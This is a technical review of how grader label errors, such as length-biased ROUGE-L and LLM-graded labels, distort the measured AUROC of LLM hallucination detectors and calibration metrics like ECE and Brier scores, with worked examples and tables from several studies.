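Changing GPT-5.4's prompt would move the same detector's AUROC by 0.07, which is more than many new detectors gain over older ones. A paper that copied an earlier detector's AUROC from another study, instead of rerunning that detector on the paper's own labels, could report an improvement that came entirely from the difference in grading.

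The factors are probably a little too low, since some of the disagreements with the annotator may be the annotator's mistakes. However, these answers were split fairly evenly, with 55% correct, which limits the shrinkage. If GPT-5.4 with the correctness prompt had the same error rates on answers from a model that was right 90% of the time, the factor would fall from 0.78 to 0.44, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.63.

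Kappa is a poor guide to the size of the effect. On Mistral-7B's answers, GPT-5.4's labels under the faithfulness prompt had a kappa of 0.021 but an attenuation factor of 0.52, close to the 0.53 for Llama's answers. GPT-5.4 accepted only three answers, all of them correct, and slightly more than half of those it rejected were incorrect. With only three answers in one class, though, an AUROC is far too noisy to use, whatever its expected value.

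Fujikawa and Sato come closer to a direct test. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel the test answers for detectors trained on GPT-5 mini's labels. With the detectors unchanged, every method's AUROC fell, by 0.013 to 0.024 on average. Sonnet's labels may contain more errors, which would lower the attenuation factor. But the detectors may also have learned some of GPT-5 mini's grading patterns, in which case the original scores were too high.

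## When label errors follow the detector's score, rankings change

The attenuation formula assumes that a grader's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. This assumption fails when some trait of the answer affects both. Length is the best-studied example. ROUGE-L rejects many correct answers because they are long, and several detectors rate long answers as more suspect. Such a detector gets credit for flagging a correct answer that the grader has wrongly rejected.

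Score-dependent error is label error that remains related to the detector's score once the answer's true correctness is held fixed. Because this error depends on the detector as well as the grader, the same labels can make one detector look better than it is and another look worse. Collecting more answers does not restore their true order.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 600 correct and 400 incorrect answers, and half of each group are long. The grader marks 40% of the long correct answers as incorrect and makes no other errors.

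| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, labelled "correct" | 300 | 180 | 480 |
| Correct, labelled "incorrect" | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Incorrect, labelled "incorrect" | 200 | 200 | 400 |

A detector that flags long answers and ignores everything else has a true AUROC of 0.50 here, because long answers are equally common among the correct and the incorrect ones. Under the grader's labels, however, 320 of the 520 "incorrect" answers are long (61.5%), compared with 180 of the 480 "correct" ones (37.5%). If ties count as half, the measured AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.62.

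The attenuation formula does apply to a useful detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 and scores unrelated to length. All the "correct" labels and 400 of the 520 "incorrect" labels are right, so the factor is 0.769 and the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.769 × 0.15 = 0.615. The useless detector therefore ranks above the useful one. A detector that flags short answers would have a measured AUROC of 0.38.

The grader's overall error rates don't reveal this problem. If the grader had rejected 20% of correct answers regardless of length, it would have made the same 120 errors and had the same kappa, but the length detector would have stayed at 0.50, below the useful detector's 0.615.

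The length detector gains in two ways. It ranks the 120 rejected answers above most of the accepted ones. The remaining accepted answers are also mostly short, so the truly incorrect answers rank higher relative to them. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for errors that depend on the answer, but it assumes the detector orders any pair with exactly one wrong label at random. Here the formula would give about 0.55, so it can badly understate the effect.

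### Traits that could link errors to scores

A detector normally has no access to the label, and the grader has no access to the detector's score. As Santilli and colleagues point out, any link between the label and the score must therefore come from the question or the answer. Besides length, they suggest rare words as a possible source, since these could make a model less certain and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

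An LLM grader's errors may also be linked to detector scores. The hedged answers that GPT-5 mini tended to reject in Fujikawa and Sato's check probably also get higher scores from some detectors. Questions with many valid answers could create a similar link, because a model's sampled answers will differ in meaning, which raises semantic entropy, and the reference list is likely to omit some valid answers. These links are plausible, but their strength is unknown.

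### Seven graders and eight detection methods

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters by changing only the labels. They compared seven graders, some at several cut-offs, on eight detection methods. The answers came from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B, on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SimpleQA. They also included two baselines that count the tokens or characters in the answer.

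Some detectors depend on answer length by design. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so a longer answer usually has a lower product and looks more suspect. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, which removes most of this effect.

The table shows rank correlations with answer length. A negative value means that graders tend to give longer answers worse labels, or that detectors tend to score them as more suspect. Probes are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

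| Grader or detector | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.8 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall, cut-off 1 | 0.0 |
| LLM grader | 0.0 |
| Sequence probability | −0.9 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 |
| Probe trained on LLM labels | 0.0 |

Sequence probability and ROUGE-L F1 both penalise long answers, so labels from ROUGE-L F1 inflate the measured performance of sequence probability. Perplexity slightly favours long answers, so the same labels understate its performance. Rankings changed as a result, with large shifts for sequence probability, perplexity and the probes. The two length counts were competitive with real detectors under most of the word-overlap and embedding graders but came last under the LLM graders. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias may explain why sequence probability ranked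 so high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark.

The reason to trust the LLM-based ranking is that the LLM grader agrees much more closely with human labels. But all 450 answers in that comparison came from Qwen2.5-7B, so the study didn't check the grader against human labels for the other three models. Annotators also had to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so faulty references went unnoticed. The detector rankings use only automatic labels.

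### Perplexity falls from 0.852 to 0.584

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels from ROUGE-L F1, with a cut-off of 0.3, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Some of the largest changes were for Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Here are the AUROCs, with ranks in brackets:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
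|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 (1) | 0.634 (6) |
| eRank | 0.925 (2) | 0.678 (2) |
| Mean length of ten sampled answers | 0.890 (3) | 0.643 (5) |
| EigenScore | 0.873 (4) | 0.669 (3) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (5) | 0.584 (7) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (6) | 0.729 (1) |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 (7) | 0.645 (4) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (8) | 0.508 (9) |
| Variation in sampled lengths | 0.516 (9) | 0.512 (8) |

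(eRank, EigenScore and LogDet measure how varied the model's internal states are, within one answer or across several.)

The best detector under ROUGE-L measures only the length of the answer. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% correct. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models' answers were often longer than that. The ROUGE-L label was therefore close to a measure of length, so the length detector could easily predict it.

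Errors unrelated to the detectors would have lowered these scores. If GPT-4o-mini's labels are right, ROUGE-L's attenuation factor is at most about 0.66, so using ROUGE-L should have lowered semantic entropy's score from 0.729 to about 0.65 and length's from 0.634 to about 0.59. Instead, the scores rose to 0.836 and 0.934, respectively.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the fall of 0.268 divided by the lower score, 0.584. Divided by the original score, 0.852, the fall is 31.5%. Another table in the paper uses the original score as the divisor, so its percentages are not comparable with the headline figure. Neither percentage is very informative, because chance on this measure is 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

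In the paper's main comparison, eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset score higher with GPT-4o-mini's labels than with ROUGE-L's, although the conclusion refers to steep drops "across all methods". On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, for example, perplexity rises from 0.733 to 0.789 and semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. ROUGE-L came closer to GPT-4o-mini on these answers, marking 58.8% correct where GPT-4o-mini marked 71.1%. With fewer answers wrongly rejected, the ordinary shrinkage may have outweighed the length bias.

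Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 may also come from a reversed score, with low perplexity predicting an "incorrect" label. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, although several detectors are close to chance and some should fall slightly below it. The researchers may have reported each detector in whichever direction scored higher. On Mistral's answers, perplexity has a correlation of −0.42 with length, so long answers tend to have low perplexity, and ROUGE-L marks long answers incorrect. Low perplexity could therefore have predicted the "incorrect" label, in which case perplexity would have scored 0.148 in the normal direction.

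### The repetition test

*The Illusion of Progress* also includes a test in which the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers. The AUROC under ROUGE-L labels rose each time:

| Dataset | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

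Repeating an answer adds no facts, so it should not change whether the answer is correct, but it can change the ROUGE-L label. For example, a correct three-word answer that passes the cut-off may fail it when written twice.

The test does not isolate the grader, because repetition can change the detector's score too. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict, so its perplexity falls. It is also unclear which detector the table describes. The original values match perplexity on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but on SQuAD the table gives an AUROC of 0.842, while the main results give 0.516 for perplexity. Although the test is good evidence that repetition can manipulate these scores, it is weak evidence about how much of the rise comes from the labels.

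### Does length still work under LLM graders?

The two studies agree that ROUGE-L flatters length but disagree about what happens under LLM graders. Santilli and colleagues find that length ranks last, while *The Illusion of Progress* describes it as competitive with complex detectors. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | one brief but complete sentence | as brief as possible, with or without five short examples |
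| Models | Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, two Mistral-7B versions | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B |
| Datasets | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD with its passages | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD without passages |
| LLM grader | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini, with refusals counted as incorrect |
| Length measure | tokens or characters in one answer | length of one answer, mean of ten samples, variation among the samples |

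Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of length measure. With five examples in the prompt, the length of a single answer averaged 0.671 on Llama, eighth of the nine detectors and close to what Santilli and colleagues found. The variation in sampled lengths did much better on Llama, at 0.751. Like semantic entropy, it measures disagreement among answers, so it captures more than wordiness. On Mistral, variation in length was the worst of the nine (0.610), while mean length came second (0.713), behind semantic entropy (0.732).

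The prompt probably matters too. Length depends largely on phrasing when the model has to write a full sentence, but when one-word answers are the norm, extra words may mean that the model is hedging or explaining itself. Results in *The Illusion of Progress* fit this explanation. Adding the five short examples raised the AUROC of answer length in five of the six model-dataset combinations, for instance from 0.673 to 0.729 for Mistral on TriviaQA.

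The treatment of refusals could also raise length's score as a detector, because "I don't have enough information" is longer than a typical short answer. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because length still scored 0.729 for Mistral on TriviaQA, where Mistral refused only 11 questions.

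The models are a less likely cause. Both studies used the same version of Mistral-7B and two of the same datasets, though Santilli and colleagues report the detectors' AUROCs only as averages. An experiment that changed only the prompt could settle much of this question.

A third result comes from Ielanskyi and colleagues, who averaged AUROCs over several LLM graders and counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three. Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of settings, behind only three other methods. Length-normalised semantic entropy ranked there most often, in 56% of settings.

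Length can therefore carry some real information about correctness, so a detector that uses it is not necessarily exploiting label errors. But LLM graders may also be biased by length. Valjakka and colleagues found that even the best graders disagreed with the annotator far more often on long answers. Santilli and colleagues found no length bias in their LLM grader, but the answers it graded were single sentences. Length's apparent success under LLM graders could still be partly due to grader error.

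### Choosing the grader that flatters a method

Since rankings depend on the grader, a researcher could pick the one that favours a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how far this could go. For each detector, they looked for the grader and settings that gave it the best ranking, and compared the result with its ranking under the averaged LLM graders. The table shows how often the detector placed in the top three:

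| Detector | Averaged LLM graders | Most flattering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| G-NLL (probability of the most likely answer) | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR (weights tokens by relevance) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Perplexity's share more than tripled, and only TokenSAR's did not rise. The increases are approximate because some of the shares in the last column cannot come from the same number of settings as those in the middle column. The grader was also chosen separately for each detector, so the last column can't be used to rank the detectors against each other.

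This can happen without any intent to mislead. Published papers use many different ROUGE-L cut-offs, and a researcher who tries a few may settle on the one that makes a new method look best. Committing to a grader before seeing the detectors' results would prevent this. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging AUROCs over several LLM graders, which makes it harder to benefit from errors particular to one grader, but averaging would not remove a bias that all the graders share.

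### Random and realistic errors in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of label error directly with TRIVIA+, their dataset of 3,224 human-labeled answers. Models answered questions using a source passage, and annotators judged whether the passage supported each answer. The labels therefore measure faithfulness to the passage, and the wrong labels do not come from comparing answers with a short reference answer.

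The researchers replaced the human labels with four faulty sets. In three of them, about 15% of the labels were wrong. For the first, they flipped labels at random. For the "dissenting annotator" set, they picked annotators at random and used those annotators' labels wherever they differed from the final label. For the "dissenting label" set, they picked individual disagreeing labels at random. The fourth set came from an LLM that was wrong on about 25% of the answers.

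The next table shows the detectors' F1 on each set of test labels. F1 here combines the share of flagged answers that are labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | LLM judge | LLM judge with examples | LLM judge, optimised prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
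| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |
| Dissenting annotator | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| LLM | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |

Random flips lowered every score by 0.04 to 0.09. Labels from dissenting annotators changed the scores by at most 0.014, and individual dissenting labels lowered them by 0.03 to 0.06. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly on hard answers, where detectors already make many mistakes. A wrong label on such an answer can make a detector's mistake count as correct, which offsets some of the drop in its score.

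Random flips also moved the fine-tuned model from last place to first, but the five scores were then within 0.013 of each other, so this may be chance. The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT had another advantage because the researchers chose cut-offs for them that maximised F1 on the test labels. The other three detectors give yes-or-no verdicts, so they had no cut-off to choose.

Training on faulty labels gave a different result. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that errors tied to particular answers are the harmful kind, but in their results they report no significant difference between these and random errors, and the scores support that finding. When tested on human labels, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.663 after training on human labels, 0.631 after random flips, 0.632 and 0.638 with the two kinds of dissent, and 0.643 with the LLM's labels. All four faulty sets lowered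 F1 slightly, and the random flips lowered it at least as much as the others.

### When the detector and the grader are the same LLM

The LLM labels raised the score of the LLM judge with examples from 0.692 to 0.929, and its accuracy from 73.8% to 93.0%. This is probably because the labels came from almost the same system. The plain LLM judge has the same accuracy as the LLM labels (74.9%), and the judge with examples uses the plain judge's prompt plus three worked examples. The judge with examples mostly reproduced the LLM labels, including the wrong ones.

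The F1 gains for SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model are weaker evidence of shared errors, because their accuracy fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.7% and from 72.7% to 68.5% respectively. F1 tends to be higher when more of the answers belong to the class being detected, and the LLM marks about 48% of the answers unfaithful, while people mark about 35%.

This is close to a worst case, because the grader and the detector get the same passage and neither gets a reference answer. In a typical study of factual questions, only the grader gets the reference, so their mistakes should overlap less. Santilli and colleagues still warn that using the same LLM in both roles could inflate a detector's measured performance, although they expect a small effect when the grader makes few errors. The risk is most obvious for detectors that prompt an LLM to judge whether an answer is true.

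### Probes trained on the grader's labels

Fujikawa and Sato warn that a classifier can learn the grader's errors from its training labels, and two probes trained by Santilli and colleagues illustrate this. The probe trained on ROUGE-L labels had a correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while the one trained on LLM labels had none. The first probe had apparently learned to treat long answers as incorrect, which would make it score better when tested on ROUGE-L labels.

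The paper's appendix describes the ROUGE-L labels used for training as recall, but the charts describe them as F1. The strong link with length suggests F1, since recall does not penalise extra words.

A fair test of such a probe needs labels from another source, preferably people.

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test. Its detector uses token probabilities, entropy and hidden states from Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-14B. The model that generated the answers also labelled them for training, by majority vote over three rounds of grading. A factual error learned by that model could therefore affect both the label and the internal states the detector uses, although access to the reference should limit this.

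Three annotators labelled 300 answers and set aside 16 as ambiguous. On the other 284, the detector had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.835 for a simpler classifier trained on the same signals and 0.785 for the best untrained method. Both trained detectors kept a clear lead under human labels, so they had learned more than the grader's mistakes. The grader also agreed well with people (kappa 0.88), which left fairly few mistakes to learn.

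The test can't show how much shared errors raised the detector's score elsewhere. Measuring that would require comparing the detector's AUROC under both sets of labels on the same 284 answers, but the main results give only the AUROC under human labels. Excluding the ambiguous answers may also have removed some of the cases where the grader was most likely to be wrong.

### Text-only baselines

A detector can also score high because of how a benchmark is built, even when the labels are accurate. HaluEval, a popular benchmark, has false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. These may differ in style from the correct answers, so a detector can tell them apart without detecting falsehood.

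In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) propose a baseline that compares only the wording of answers, without access to the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe of a model's hidden states scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Noisier labels on those answers could explain part of the drop. Still, a probe that does no better than comparing wording gives little evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond what the wording shows.

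Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector followed the same pattern. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, but 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the false statements arose naturally.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any detector that scores within 0.05 of the text baseline on the same data. This is a useful warning sign, but their baseline needs care because it uses the reference answer, which a detector normally does not see. The formula also compares the false answer in each pair with the reference, so it produces one number per question and does not specify how to score the two answers separately. For HaluBench, where models write their own answers, they report inconsistent baselines of about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. The best probes reached 0.91 there, so their lead is either about 0.41 or about 0.14.

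Answer length is an even simpler baseline for studies with automatic graders, and it needs no reference. If length alone scores 0.93, as it did for Mistral under ROUGE-L, the labels probably depend on length, and another detector's 0.85 is hard to interpret. A low score for length doesn't rule out some other bias shared by the grader and the detector.

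## What label errors do to calibration claims

If label errors are unrelated to two detectors' scores, the better detector still has the higher AUROC on average. The same errors can bias calibration figures, because these depend on the share of answers labelled correct and not just on the order of the scores. A grader that rejects correct answers at random lowers that share and makes the model look overconfident.

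### Measured accuracy at a given confidence

Take all the answers that a model gives with the same confidence. Let t be the share that are really correct, s the strict error and l the lenient error. The grader accepts a share 1 − s of the correct answers and a share l of the incorrect ones, so

measured accuracy = t(1 − s) + (1 − t)l.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) derives the same relation for annotators who make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to people who check a model's answers, so human labels can bias the result too.

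The table shows a perfectly calibrated model under a grader with a strict error of 20% and a lenient error of 3%:

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.5% | 8.5 |
| 70% | 56.9% | 13.1 |
| 90% | 72.3% | 17.7 |
| 100% | 80.0% | 20.0 |

The gap grows with confidence because more of the answers are correct and can be wrongly rejected. Below about 13% confidence, lenient errors outnumber strict ones, and the model looks slightly underconfident.

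Lenient errors can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and the grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Real graders can be this lenient. In the comparison of seven graders described earlier, Llama-3-8B with the correctness prompt rejected 4% of the correct answers and accepted 66% of the incorrect ones. With those error rates, the model's measured accuracy would also be 90%.

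The formula assumes the same error rates at every confidence level. If a grader rejects hedged answers more often, and the model is less confident in those answers, the strict errors will cluster at low confidence and the distortion will have a different shape.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share labelled correct in each bin. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a score of 0 is perfect. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that label noise changes only the share labelled correct.

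Suppose the perfectly calibrated model above gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, 300 at 70% and 200 at 50%. Its true ECE is 0, but the grader's labels give an expected gap of 0.5 × 0.177 + 0.3 × 0.131 + 0.2 × 0.085 = 0.145. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this bias, and Hanada and Futami show that averaging several annotators' labels or taking their majority vote doesn't generally remove it either.

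Random errors can even reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose both are right 90% of the time, but one states 90% confidence and the other 72%. Under this grader, the first has an ECE of 0.177 and the second has 0.003. The underconfident model scores better because its confidence happens to match the rate at which the grader accepts its answers.

### Recalibration on faulty labels

If a model is overconfident, researchers can adjust its confidence with a function fitted on labelled answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, and temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. All three methods fit the grader's labels, so with enough data and a flexible function, the adjusted confidence becomes the probability that the grader will accept the answer, not the probability that the answer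 is correct.

For the calibrated model above, the best-fitting map would lower 90% confidence to 72% and 100% to 80%. A system that shows only answers with at least 85% confidence would then show no answers. On a test set labelled by the same grader, the adjusted confidence would still look almost perfectly calibrated.

Hanada and Futami tested this on four datasets of tabular data, such as income and credit records. They simulated two to four error-prone annotators, fitted the maps to their averaged labels, and measured ECE with the original labels. The ECEs below are multiplied by 100:

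| Dataset | Before | Temperature | Platt | Fixed bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1 | 11.8 | 10.6 |

Recalibration made the ECE worse in 11 of the 12 cases and left it almost unchanged in the other. When the researchers first adjusted the labels for estimated error rates, recalibration improved the ECE in 11 of the 12 cases, so the main problem was the labels rather than the recalibration methods.

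The same pattern appeared with real human errors, on photographs that people had sorted into types of animal and vehicle. After recalibration, the ECE fell from 0.028 to about 0.005 when measured with the annotators' averaged labels, but rose when measured with the dataset's original labels.

ECE can also miss a change from overconfidence to underconfidence, because it ignores the direction of the gaps. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) gives results for classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, with temperatures fitted on data containing the same kind of errors:

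| Wrong labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, symmetric | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, between easily confused classes | −7.2 | 8.9 |
| 20%, symmetric | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 40%, symmetric | −24.3 | 24.4 |

With 10% wrong labels, the ECE looks slightly better than with clean labels, although the classifier has become underconfident. Each row with added errors comes from a single run, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on wrong labels from the effect of fitting temperatures to them.

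### How one wrong label changes a Brier comparison

Researchers can choose between raw confidence and several recalibrated versions by comparing Brier scores. Feng and colleagues derive how much a wrong label affects this choice. For one answer, let p₁ and p₂ be the confidences from two rules, y the true label and z the grader's label, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Under the grader's label, the difference between the squared gaps is

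(p₁ − z)² − (p₂ − z)² = p₁² − p₂² − 2z(p₁ − p₂).

Under the true label, the difference is the same with y in place of z. Subtracting the second from the first gives the effect of the grader's error:

shift = −2(p₁ − p₂)(z − y).

A negative shift favours the first rule, here the isotonic map. In one published case, exact match rejected a correct answer to which the isotonic map gave a confidence of 0.72 and the model itself gave 1.00. The shift is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56. Under the true label, the model's raw confidence has the lower squared error by 0.08 (0 against 0.28²), but under the exact-match label, the isotonic map has the lower error by 0.48 (0.72² against 1).

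A label error affects the comparison between two rules only if they give the answer different confidence. A strict error, which marks a correct answer wrong, favours the less confident rule, while a lenient error, which marks a wrong answer correct, favours the more confident one. Random strict errors therefore don't cancel out if one rule is less confident on most of the correct answers. A map fitted to overly strict labels is usually less confident on those answers, so it has an advantage when researchers test it on the same kind of labels.

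### Choosing a rule with exact-match labels

Feng and colleagues tested whether label errors could change which rule a researcher chooses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and HotpotQA. In a separate call, each model stated the probability that its answer was correct.

Using only exact-match labels, the researchers fitted Platt and isotonic maps on 107 questions. On another 48, they used the same labels to choose the rule with the lowest Brier score for each combination of model and dataset. The options included raw confidence and a constant probability for every answer. They chose a recalibrated map for four of the six combinations and the constant for the other two.

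They fixed these choices before annotators labelled the answers to 90 test questions. The annotators judged 141 of the 180 answers correct or incorrect, and nearly all the others were abstentions. On those 141 answers, exact-match labels made the chosen rules look 0.239 better than raw confidence. With human labels, the same rules were 0.103 worse than raw confidence (0.220 against 0.117; 95% interval for the difference, 0.033 to 0.166).

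Only the labels differed between the two comparisons. Exact match's only errors on these answers were rejecting 48 correct ones, so every error favoured the less confident rule. The formula implies that the chosen rules were, on average, about 50 points less confident than the model on those 48 answers.

The Brier scores below use the human labels:

| Model and dataset | Answers | Chosen rule | Raw confidence | Chosen rule's score | Difference |
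|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NQ | 20 | isotonic | 0.186 | 0.502 | +0.316 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 20 | Platt | 0.151 | 0.225 | +0.075 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 26 | isotonic | 0.154 | 0.243 | +0.089 |
| DeepSeek, NQ | 23 | constant | 0.083 | 0.302 | +0.218 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 25 | constant | 0.041 | 0.004 | −0.037 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | 27 | isotonic | 0.104 | 0.118 | +0.014 |

The chosen rule did worse in five of the six combinations, but only the interval for DeepSeek on NQ excludes zero. The losses were largest on NQ. TriviaQA's long alias lists may have kept its losses smaller, though the groups are too small to tell. DeepSeek's result on TriviaQA is a special case, because a constant can score 0.004 only if all 25 answers were correct.

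### Correct answers withheld

A worse Brier score matters in practice if a system shows an answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The table compares the chosen rules with raw confidence, per 100 answers. The net value adds 1 for each correct answer shown and subtracts 1, 4 or 9 for each wrong one, depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | Change in correct answers shown | Change in wrong answers shown | Change in net value (95% interval) |
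|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −28.4 | −2.8 | −25.5 (−34.7 to −16.1) |
| 0.8 | −57.4 | −7.8 | −26.2 (−46.4 to −1.5) |
| 0.9 | −56.7 | −7.8 | +13.5 (−26.8 to +61.7) |

At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules withheld 81 more of the 115 correct answers to stop 11 more wrong ones. The gain at 0.9 depends on 19 answers for which the model's confidence was exactly 0.9. If the system required confidence above 0.9, the gain would become a loss of 1.4.

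Lowering the thresholds doesn't fully solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues set them so that the chosen rules showed at least as many answers as raw confidence did, those rules let through 17 wrong answers instead of 11. The constant probably accounts for part of this, because it can't separate good answers from bad ones.

### The smaller result on fresh questions

The researchers repeated the test on 255 new questions, this time choosing one rule for both models and all three datasets. Exact-match labels led them to choose the isotonic map, which looked 0.121 better than raw confidence on 144 test answers. With human labels, it was 0.017 worse, with an interval from 0.031 better to 0.060 worse. Counting the 32 abstentions as failures made it 0.051 worse, and the whole interval was then on the worse side of zero. Both tests give good evidence that exact match distorted the comparison,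 but only the first clearly shows that it led to a worse choice.

LLM graders can have the same problem. On 134 of the fresh answers, human labels favoured raw confidence over each of the three alternatives by 0.020 to 0.026. Exact match reversed all three comparisons, and so did the LLM graders that were given only the references. LLM graders that were also given a prepared set of facts agreed with the human labels on all three. In the first test, however, the reference-only LLM graders favoured raw confidence.

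Recalibration can also improve on raw confidence when the labels are reasonably good. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate 998 answers from EVOUNA, and most of its ratings were 0 or 1. A Platt map fitted to EVOUNA's human labels had a Brier score of 0.208, compared with about 0.25 for raw confidence. Selecting by exact match or token F1 would still have favored the constant, whose Brier score was 0.042 worse than the Platt map's.

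### Two influential calibration claims

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Label errors are a minor threat to this result because the model picks a lettered option. Grading doesn't require matching different wordings of an answer, so only a wrong answer key could cause a label error.

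The paper's results on open questions are less secure. The researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and labelled them by string comparison, then tested the predictions on held-out questions labelled the same way. They describe P(IK) as very well calibrated on TriviaQA, but this means it predicts how often the string comparison will accept the model's answers.

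If the string comparison rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, a question that the model gets right 80% of the time would ideally get a P(IK) of 72%, and this would look perfectly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues put ten example questions and answers in each prompt so that the model's answers would suit the comparison. This probably reduced the number of correct answers rejected, but they give no error rate.

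In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied five chat models and found that confidence stated in words or numbers was often better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated samples. Because exact match can reject correct answers that are worded differently, they asked an LLM whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. They used GPT-3.5 for SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA, but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator on that dataset. They report no error rate for either grader.

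The ECEs for stated confidence differ greatly between datasets:

| Model and prompt | TriviaQA (GPT-4 labels) | SciQ (GPT-3.5 labels) | TruthfulQA (GPT-3.5 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The two datasets with the less reliable grader have much higher ECEs for a single guess. If a perfectly calibrated model always stated 90% confidence, a strict error of 22% would produce an ECE of 0.20, and a strict error of 39% would produce an ECE of 0.35. Some of the overconfidence on TruthfulQA is probably real, since its questions invite common misconceptions, but the paper doesn't give enough information to separate it from grader error.

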